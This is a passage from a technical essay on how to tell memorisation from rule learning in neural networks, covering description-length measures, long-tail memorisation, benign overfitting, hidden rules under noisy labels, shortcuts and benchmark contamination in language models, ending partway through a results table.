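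Parity is an extreme case. If the sender and receiver use an ideal learner, which starts with all $2^{169}$ parity rules and discards those that don't fit, they need at most 169 bits to send the labels of Abbe and Sandon's 1,000 training pictures. If they use a network trained by ordinary gradient descent, they need at least about 1,000 bits, because its predictions on new pictures are no better than guesses. A long code is therefore evidence that the learner hasn't found a rule, but a rule may still exist.

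In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose subtracting the test loss instead of the training loss. They add up the losses during the first pass through the data, continue training if necessary, then subtract $n$ times the final test loss. Since memorised labels don't lower the test loss, this should count only the information that helps with new examples. They want to use this measure to find out whether further training of a language model teaches it something new or brings out an ability it already had.

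Donoway and colleagues expect the measure to average zero for random labels. This holds if the test loss stays at the level of uniform guessing, but a network that memorises its labels often becomes overconfident on new inputs. If the test loss on ten classes rises from 3.32 to 5 bits, the result for 50,000 random labels is about −84,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues take a negative average to mean that training has made predictions on new data worse. The measure is therefore more reliable if training stops before that happens.

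### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Whether data look random can depend on how much computing power the learner has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities that take this into account. Among all programs that can run within a time limit $T$, they choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

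Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using that program. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term, evaluated for $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

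Random labels have almost no epiplexity and a great deal of entropy. A longer program wouldn't reduce the second term, which is an average over all the labels that might occur, because a table of one set would be useless for the others. Epiplexity is therefore a property of the data's source, not of a trained network, so a network may have stored 166,096 bits about random labels even though their epiplexity is close to zero.

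The time limit matters for data that follow a rule but look random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a much longer string of bits. Someone with unlimited time could try every key, so the string contains no more information than the key. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can predict the string noticeably better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner restricted to fast programs, the string has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

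They also tested language models on cellular automata, which are simple rules for updating a row of black and white cells. The new colour of each cell depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies black or white for each of the eight possible combinations of these three colours, so it takes just 8 bits to write down. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates.

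With rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the loss fell quickly and stayed low, so there was little structure to learn and little randomness left. With rule 30, the loss didn't fall at all, and the data looked completely random. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, which indicated a lot of structure and some randomness. The three rules were the same length, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much a network can learn from the data.

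Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a neural network's loss curve. The simpler of their two methods subtracts the final network's loss from the loss on each new example and adds up the differences. If the loss is 3 bits per example for the first 10,000 examples and 1 bit after that, the estimate is 20,000 bits, however long training continues. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same calculation.

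Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary, so it could be too high or too low. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit. Their other method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to transmit that data. This gives an actual code for the second network, but the method usually takes two to ten times as long to run. The first method's estimates were typically several times larger, although both methods tended to rank datasets in the same order.

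Estimates from loss curves can also miss a rule that a fast program could apply. A short, fast program can count the black squares on a grid and output whether the number is odd or even, so these parity labels contain no randomness under the definition of time-bounded entropy. But a network trained by gradient descent would not reduce its loss on new pictures, so the estimate would count every label as random. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict the definition to models that a particular training procedure can reach. The parity of the whole grid would then count as random for ordinary gradient training.

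## Networks that learn the rule and store exceptions

A network can learn a rule and also store examples that break it. For instance, the language models that memorised wrong sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 still got nearly all new sums right. Storing exceptions can lower the test error if new inputs resemble the exceptions. It can also raise the test error so much that the network seems not to have learned the rule.

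### Why the lowest test error can require memorisation

Feldman, whose score compares networks trained with and without an example, also argued that learners often have to memorise labels to get the lowest possible test error. His argument starts with the fact that each class is a mixture of subgroups. Photos of birds, for example, show many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common, but a large share of photos belong to rare ones, which form the "long tail" of the distribution.

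The next premise is that a network can't label a subgroup reliably until it has trained on at least one member. Many subgroups will appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ photos. If such a subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of all photos, fitting its one training example lowers the test error by about $1/n$, but if the subgroup is far rarer, fitting the example barely lowers it.

A learner can't tell from a single example, such as a photo of a hairless cat in a jumper, whether it comes from a subgroup that will turn up again or is a one-off. Ignoring all such photos would lose the useful ones too, so the learner does best on average by fitting them all.

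Feldman proved this for a simple model in which each subgroup is a single point, all the labels are correct, and the learner doesn't know in advance which points are common. The expected test error then satisfies

$$\text{test error} \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[u], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

The lowest error that any learner could achieve is opt. The number of points that appear once in the training set and that the trained model still labels wrongly is $u$. The frequency of a randomly chosen point is $\alpha$, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared exactly once.

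In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 points and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common point has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Getting all of these examples wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error. Guessing among ten labels would get a tenth of them right, so the error would be about 7 points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

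The same reasoning supports fitting some wrong labels. If an example is the only one from its subgroup, its label is the best evidence available, even if labels are occasionally wrong. If the subgroup has many other examples, the network can learn the correct label from them, so fitting a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

The argument applies only when no rule would let the learner label a new subgroup. A network that has learned to add modulo 113, for example, can work out 100 + 50 without having seen it. Fitting an example must also help with others like it. It doesn't on the parity task, where the closest stored picture is as likely to have the wrong label as the right one. The argument is therefore much stronger for photos than for arithmetic.

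### What happens without the memorised examples

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They had trained networks on random subsets of the data to estimate memorisation scores, and they used the same networks to measure the influence of each training photo on each test photo. This influence is how much more often networks labelled the test photo correctly if the training photo was in their subset.

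On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training photos with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The memorised photos included mislabelled ones and outliers, but as a group they were more useful than ordinary photos, probably because most ordinary photos have many others like them.

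The results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photos, are closer to the theory. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photo raised accuracy on a test photo of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test photos, 774 of which depended on one training photo. Removing the training photos in these pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test photos, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Each stored exception thus helped almost exclusively with a few similar inputs.

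Part of this benefit is an artefact. When the influence was above 40 points, the two photos were almost always near-duplicates or part of the same series, so the test photo wasn't really new. But the influence was weaker in more than 80% of the pairs, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects from different series.

Removing a photo also isn't the same as training on it without memorising it. Differentially private training comes closer, because it keeps every example but limits how much any one can affect the trained model. Feldman cites experiments in which it lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. If the theory is right, such limits should reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups.

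Arpit and colleagues took their dropout results as a sign that memorisation isn't necessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of their networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%. A gap that large means the networks were still memorising many labels.

Later work has extended and qualified the theory. Zhou, Ma and Ge argue in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features. The survey *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that many memorised examples don't help with any test example. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says that it is unclear whether the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets, and that memorising can lower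 accuracy if many labels are wrong.

### When fitting noise does no harm

The long-tail argument explains why fitting rare examples can help, but not why networks can fit many wrong labels and still do well on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and it is easiest to understand in linear regression.

Suppose there are 100 training examples. Each input has one strong component, which determines the label, and a million irrelevant weak ones, each with a millionth of the strong one's variance. Many solutions fit the training labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest weights. If one label is too high by 1, this solution can absorb most of the error by giving every weak component a tiny weight that matches its value in that example. On that example, the million contributions add up to about 1. On a new input, their signs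 are random, so they mostly cancel and add up to about $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$. A hundred errors of this size together shift a new prediction by about 0.01.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along independent directions, and define

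$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

Both measure the effective number of directions after the first $k$. If those directions all have the same variance, both equal their number. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Up to constant factors, fitting labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then adds

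$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the expected squared error on new inputs. Overfitting is benign if $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$ all approach zero as $n$ grows. The condition on $r_0/n$ ensures that the model still recovers the rule. In the example, $k^*$ is 1 and $R_1$ is a million, so the noise adds about $0.0101\,\sigma^2$.

The conditions fail if the variances fall off as $1/k^2$. Then $r_k$ is only about $k$, so $k^*$ is at least of the same order as $n$. There are too few weak directions to absorb the noise, and the extra error is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$ no matter how much data there is. If the list of variances is fixed and infinite, they have to fall off just slowly enough, for example as $1/(k \ln^2(k+1))$. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

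The result also depends on how one measures the size of the weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when a solution minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, normally distributed inputs can give very different results from inputs with other distributions.

George, Murray and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (2023). Each input combines a signal of strength $\gamma$ with random noise of strength $1 - \gamma$, and a small share of the training labels are flipped. When the signal is strong, the network learns it and never fits the flipped labels. When the signal is very weak, the network uses the noise to fit every label and does badly on new inputs. At intermediate signal strengths, the network fits every label and still does well on new inputs.

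This middle range runs from about $\sqrt{\log n/d}$ to $1/n$, ignoring constants, where $d$ is the length of the input. The range exists only if $d$ is larger than about $n^2 \log n$, which is seven million for $n = 1{,}000$ examples. The theorem shows that benign overfitting is possible in a network, but it doesn't explain why it happens on ordinary photos, because a CIFAR-10 photo has only 3,072 numbers.

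In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a sharp boundary between good and bad outcomes when the noise is in the inputs and every label is correct. But on the good side, their network hardly memorises the noise, so it is not an example of a network that learns the rule and also stores exceptions.

When memorisation harms generalisation, preventing it can help a network learn the rule. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that, for a similar network, ordinary gradient descent fits the training data but has a test error of at least 24%. Flipping a few randomly chosen labels at each step keeps the network from fitting the noise. The training loss then stays high, but the test error becomes small.

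### Scoring rules and facts together

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) treats fitted exceptions as facts worth remembering, like the capital of France or the past tense of "go", whereas research on benign overfitting treats them as something to tolerate.

Farné and colleagues train a model on inputs that are lists of random numbers. A share $\varepsilon$ of the training labels are coin tosses, which stand for the facts. The rest follow a "teacher" rule, which gives +1 if a certain weighted sum of the input is positive and −1 if it is negative. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The trained model's recall error is the share of coin-toss labels it gets wrong, and its rule error is the share of fresh inputs on which its output differs from the teacher's. A model that had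 learned only the rule would have a recall error of 50%, because half of the coin tosses match the rule by chance.

A linear model can't learn the rule and recall the facts well at the same time. With $\varepsilon$ = 10% and about 2.2 training examples for each number in the input, its best rule error is 20.8%, close to the 20.1% of an ideal learner. But with the settings that achieve this, it gets many of the facts wrong, and settings that improve its recall increase its rule error.

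Extra capacity lets a model both learn the rule and store the facts. Farné and colleagues passed the inputs through fixed random nonlinear features and trained only the weights on those features. As they added features, the model could reach lower error on the rule and the facts at once, and with enough features it could recall every fact. With infinitely many features, the method becomes kernel regression, which bases its answer on how similar a new input is to each training input. The kernel $K(\rho)$ converts the overlap $\rho$ between two inputs into a similarity.

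Regularisation, here a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, reduces recall. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, any nonlinear kernel recalls every fact. The rule error is often lowest at a larger $\lambda$, so tuning the model for test error alone may reduce its recall of facts.

The choice of kernel determines how severe this conflict is. In the limit of long inputs, only two properties of the kernel matter:

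$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

Different random inputs have an overlap close to 0. The kernel is nearly linear there, and $\mu_1$ measures the strength of this linear part, which learns the rule. An input has an overlap of 1 with itself, and $\mu_\star$ measures the resulting extra similarity. This extra similarity lets the model correct its answer for one training input with little effect on others, much as the weak components do in linear regression.

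With a squared loss, the best regularisation strength depends on the share of facts through the number $q = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$. It is

$$\lambda = q\,\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2$$

or zero if this is negative. A larger $\mu_\star$ therefore reduces the need for regularisation. At $\varepsilon$ = 10%, $q$ is 0.94. A kernel with $\mu_\star^2 = 0.94\,\mu_1^2$ needs no regularisation, so it has the lowest rule error of any of these kernels and also recalls every fact. If $\mu_\star$ is smaller, reaching that rule error requires regularisation, which costs some recall. If it is larger, the model recalls everything but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common training loss, no kernel achieves both optima exactly, though some come close.

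These methods are still slow to learn the rule when some labels are random. With a squared loss, the rule error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples, whereas an ideal learner would need twice as many. The rate is the same at every regularisation strength, so memorisation isn't the cause. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can both learn the rule at the faster rate and recall the facts.

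They also ran the test on CIFAR-10 photos, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were random labels on photos of cars. With fixed kernels, the conflict remained, and the best kernel for cats and dogs was not the best for a model that also had to recall every car's label. The conflict was smaller when networks learned their own features. Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 photos, including 1,228 cars, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random features, the model with the lowest test error got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. With features learned by a two-layer network, error fell on both the test photos and the cars, but some conflict remained. With features learned by a four-layer network, the model with the lowest test error got every car label right.

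This is good evidence that learned features can reduce the conflict, though Farné and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to depth alone. The task is also easier than the theoretical one because the random labels are all on cars. Cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can store their labels without changing how it classifies the animals. A harder test would put the random labels on some of the cats and dogs.

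### A rule hidden behind wrong answers

Liu and Lu studied exceptions that interfere with the rule. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, after replacing up to 80% of the training labels with wrong answers. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,380 training sums kept their correct label. The rule was still detectable in principle, because the correct answer appeared 20% of the time and each wrong answer less than 1%.

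Large enough networks fitted every label, right or wrong. When most labels were wrong, these networks did badly on the test sums, although their larger size often helped. From test error alone, one would conclude that they had mostly memorised.

The rule was nevertheless present in their weights. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Each list can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. For each neuron, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in the answer weights and deleted all the other frequencies from the three lists. Without further training, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80% of its training labels had been wrong. A network built from the deleted frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new sums.

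One might suspect that the filter itself supplied the rule. The main evidence against this is how the waves line up. A neuron that squares its input, for example, computes

$$\left(\cos(wa+\varphi_a) + \cos(wb+\varphi_b)\right)^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers, $w$ sets the frequency, and $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$ are the phases, or starting points, of the waves. Multiplying this out gives a term $\cos(w(a+b)+\varphi_a+\varphi_b)$, which depends on the sum. The answer wave $\cos(wc+\varphi_c)$ matches it at $c = a + b$ only if $\varphi_c = \varphi_a + \varphi_b$. Liu and Lu's main networks used a different nonlinear function (ReLU), but their phases satisfied this equation approximately. In networks trained on subtraction, $\varphi_c$ was close to $\varphi_a - \varphi_b$ instead. The filter doesn't adjust the phases to fit either equation, so the networks must have learned these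 relations in training.

The exceptions probably do more harm here than in benign overfitting because different sums share weights. The weights for the number 57 affect every sum that contains 57, so changing them to fit one wrong label also changes the scores for many other sums.

The rule and the stored exceptions separated less completely in a transformer. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training labels the model reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

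Liu and Lu also suggest why their networks fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones. When each update uses the whole training set and the wrong labels are a minority, each wrong label can get a larger push than each correct one. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, which most training uses.

The evidence from handwritten digits is weaker than it looks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one pass. A network that gives the correct digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine, it will match about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of them without having memorised any. After the second pass, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones.

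The filtering result implies that a high test error doesn't prove a network has failed to learn the rule, because the rule may be present in the weights while memorised labels distort the answers. In these networks, the test error measured the combined performance of the rule and the stored exceptions.

Finding the hidden rule took considerable knowledge of the task. The filter uses no labels, but Liu and Lu had to know the order of the numbers, which the network receives as unrelated symbols. They also had to know that waves are a natural way to represent modular addition, an idea they took from an exact solution for a simpler network.

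Liu and Lu also tried a more general method. They ranked neurons by how strongly each could affect the output, then kept the group that did best on a separate set of correctly labelled sums. This improved test accuracy much less than the filter did, and mainly when few labels were wrong. Most of the rule was apparently spread across many neurons that also helped to store the exceptions, so removing whole neurons couldn't separate the two. For a task like telling cats from dogs, nobody knows what form the rule would take in the weights, so there is no comparable filter to try.

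## Low test error without the rule

A network can also have a low test error without learning the rule. A test covers only a sample of the possible inputs, so any method that works on that sample will score well, even if it fails on other inputs.

### Copying the nearest answer

The simplest such method is to copy the label of the most similar training example, which works if the test items are close enough to the training items. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test photos in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

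A network that labelled every duplicate correctly and guessed on the rest would have a test error of 0.967 × 90% = 87% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 × 99% = 89% on CIFAR-100. Duplicates therefore can't account for the low test errors of good networks, but they can change which of two networks looks better. If a network has a true error of 20% on new CIFAR-100 photos and labels every duplicate correctly, its measured error is 18%. That is lower than the 19% measured for a network that has a true error of 19% and gains nothing from the duplicates.

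The problem is far worse if nearly every test item has a near-copy in the training set, as happens when someone randomly splits the frames of a video into training and test sets. One can check whether copying is enough by running a program that only copies answers from the training set. On the parity task, this program's error is about 50%, so a network that does much better must be doing something other than copying. If the program's error is close to zero, a network's low test error is no evidence that it has learned the rule.

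### Shortcuts that hold in both sets

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but isn't part of the rule. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a likely case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other.

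They measured success by the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

The pneumonia network probably used the hospital system as a shortcut. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave 0.861 on the original test, and a network could identify the hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network must have learned something about the disease too, because it scored 0.815 on the third set, well above guessing, and the hospital system was no help within that set. The drop alone wouldn't prove there was a shortcut, since different machines or patients can also raise the error.

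A larger test set from the original two hospital systems would not have revealed the problem, and most of the other measures that separate memorisation from learning would not have either. These measures detect whether what the network learned carries over to new examples from the same source, and a shortcut does carry over. A network that relies on a shortcut has a falling learning curve, beats the random-label control and agrees with a network trained on separate data. It may also store very little information, because a shortcut can be shorter to describe than the rule.

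### Many partial heuristics in place of a method

A network can also combine many rough heuristics, none of which is the rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) examined how several language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They found separate neurons that responded to simple patterns in the numbers and raised the scores of answers that fitted them, rather than a stored table or a general method for subtraction. One neuron might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest score even though no neuron computes the difference.

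To check that the models depended on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the ones whose patterns matched a given problem. Accuracy fell more than when they switched off the same number of other neurons.

The network that adds modulo 113 also combines partial evidence, but the sum of its five cosines is largest at the right answer for every pair of numbers. Patterns based on ranges and final digits give the right answer only where enough of them overlap. If the test contains only numbers from the range where they do, test error will be low even if the network fails on larger numbers.

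Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for a missing law of physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the model's outputs looked nothing like this, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

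Predicting orbits doesn't strictly require the law of force, because a planet's next position follows closely from the ellipse it has been tracing. If the rule is the function from past positions to the next one, the model had learned it very well for solar systems like those in its training data. It lacked the law of force, which would have let it handle a different question about the same planets. Even this is not quite certain, because a network can hold a rule that doesn't show in its answers, and may still not show after further training.

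### Leaked questions in language models

In the experiments on parity and modular addition, the researchers chose the training examples, so they knew the test items were new. Language models train on so much text that nobody can be sure a published test isn't in it. Deleting exact copies of the test leaves any translations, reworded versions or forum posts that discuss the answers.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a test of 500 competition mathematics problems. The data contained a 15-word passage from the middle of the problem for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to search for one (53%). They contained a 25-word passage, which is very unlikely to match by chance, for 77 of the 219 problems long enough for that search (35%).

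Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show that it raised the score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of language models from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the training text. This test set has 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. For the largest model, which had 344 million weights, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

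The test loss changed much sooner than the score. A single copy brought nearly every model's loss below the lowest level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated any amount of training on clean text could reach.

Memorised solutions were also fragile. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the scores of lightly contaminated models fell by about half, while those of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and a longer solution gives more chances for this to happen.

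They also trained some of the models further on MATH's separate training problems. This raised the test loss of models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test, but the loss on problems with changed numbers fell in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were apparently forgetting stored solutions while learning something more general.

It is hard to say what these results imply for current models, which are far larger. In these experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, and large models train on a great deal of fresh text.

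### How much a leak can add

There is a simple limit on how much leaked items can raise a score. Suppose that a model would get a share $a$ of the items right without any leak, that a share $q$ of the items have leaked, and that leaked items are no easier or harder than the others. If it gets every leaked item right, its score is

$$a + q(1 - a)$$

so the leak adds at most $q(1-a)$. A model that would score 70% gains at most 4.1 points if 13.8% of the items have leaked. A model that would score 20% gains up to 42 points if 53% have leaked. Leaks can therefore distort scores on hard tests much more than on tests that the model could nearly master anyway.

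The 13.8% figure comes from Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and counted a question as contaminated if enough of its wording and its correct answer appeared in the search results. They estimate that leaks raise MMLU scores by 4 points on average, but they calculated this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, rather than measuring it. The formula also gives higher estimates for more accurate models, even though a model that already gets most questions right has less to gain.

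Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key provide another way to check for memorisation. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 6.5% for MMLU. If 5% of the answers in a key are plainly wrong, someone who always finds the right answer scores 95%. A model that scores 99% must match most of the wrong answers, which suggests that it has stored them, much as a network stores random labels. This inference is weaker if the questions are ambiguous or if a model might make the same mistakes independently.

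Islam and colleagues avoid old answer keys by having language models write new questions from textbook chapters. Experts checked a random sample and found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance ones. New questions can't have leaked word for word, but similar ones may already be online. Anand notes that problems similar to several in AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, were on the web before the contest took place.

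### Rewording questions and changing their numbers

If a model has stored a question word for word, rewording it should lower the model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their contaminated models on questions in which they had changed only the wording or only the numbers. In both cases, scores fell to nearly zero, the level of the uncontaminated models, at every model size and number of copies.

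This is clear evidence of memorisation, but it was easy to detect because models this small can't do competition mathematics and could only reproduce stored solutions. A large model that has stored a solution and also learned a method can use the method when the question changes, so its accuracy will drop only slightly.

Reddy and Karmakar tested six larger models, all now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on reworded versions of 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. The indirect wording lowered accuracy by 7 points overall and by 19.8 points in law and ethics, though each subject had only about 17 questions.

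These drops overstate memorisation if the new version is harder. When a question describes a historical event instead of naming it, the model must first work out which event it is. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy rose from 58.8% on the originals to 67.7% on the reworded questions. Its memory of the originals can't explain that increase. With so few questions, the changes for individual models could be mostly noise or differences in difficulty.

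Rewording a question can also fail to detect memorisation. A model may have trained on several versions of the same question, or it may have stored the link between the question's content and the answer rather than the exact words. Changing the numbers detects this better, because the stored answer becomes wrong. However, a model that knows the method can still fail if the new numbers are harder.

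A model may pass both tests because it has seen thousands of questions of the same type. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model trained on three school mathematics questions with one trained on 10,000. They argue that the first model may have to reason to answer the next question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. They count the second case as a form of contamination too.

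Treating this like a leak seems a mistake, because learning a rule from examples, in Valiant's sense, means getting the 10,001st question right after training on 10,000 different ones. The worry is legitimate, but it is about how widely the rule applies. The model may have learned a rule that works for school mathematics questions of a certain form but not for other kinds of problem.

### Hiding part of a question

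Another kind of test hides part of a question and checks whether the model can fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar hid either one word of the question or one wrong answer option. Their test flagged 72.5% of the questions on average across the six models, while the web search flagged 13.8%.

The models restored the hidden word exactly 47% of the time, but this is a poor estimate of how many questions they had memorised, because a single missing word is often obvious from the rest of the sentence. They reproduced a missing wrong answer option exactly only 14% of the time. This is much harder to do without having seen the option, though it is sometimes easy to guess from the others.

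Anand studied the errors of the reproduction test when it is applied to benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion weights, completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each problem's text. It completed almost none of the problems published after its training.

To count false positives, Anand gave seven other models 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than every model, so none of the models can have memorised them. When shown 40% or 60% of each problem, no model completed any of the 60 exactly. When shown 80%, the models completed 8.6% of all the problems exactly, and 6.2% of the 2026 problems. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to predict from the preceding text.

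The number of hidden words matters even at 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the original text on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems when at most eight words were hidden, but on only 5.5% when at least 25 were. To separate recall from predictability, Anand counted a completion only if models from other families did badly on the same problem. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 11.4% of the problems, and no model outside its family succeeded on more than 1.6%. This is good evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had stored something particular to this test.

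False negatives are harder to count, because nobody knows for certain what a model should have memorised. One possible case is a model made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on another model's worked solutions. It completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 54.6% for the original. The extra training may have reduced the model's tendency to reproduce problems word for word while leaving any advantage the leak gave in solving them. Anand treats this result as consistent with a missed leak, but not as proof of one.

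Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the steps that models write before answering and asked for the answer at once, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. With no steps at all, the models solved about a fifth of a set of school mathematics problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. They could rarely answer AIME problems early.

A model that gives the right answer immediately may have memorised it or calculated it internally. Memorisation is plausible here because the models derive from the Qwen2.5 family and the English problems had been public for years. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found signs of partial memorisation, but they conclude that the models also calculate some answers internally.

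### Right once and right every time

A model that has learned the rules behind a set of new, simple questions should get almost all of them right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, whose members differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image.

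Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of the six answers to a question, picked at random, are all correct, then multiplied these chances for the four questions in a family. A family scores 1 only if all 24 answers are correct, and a single wrong answer cuts the score to 1/3.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
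|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

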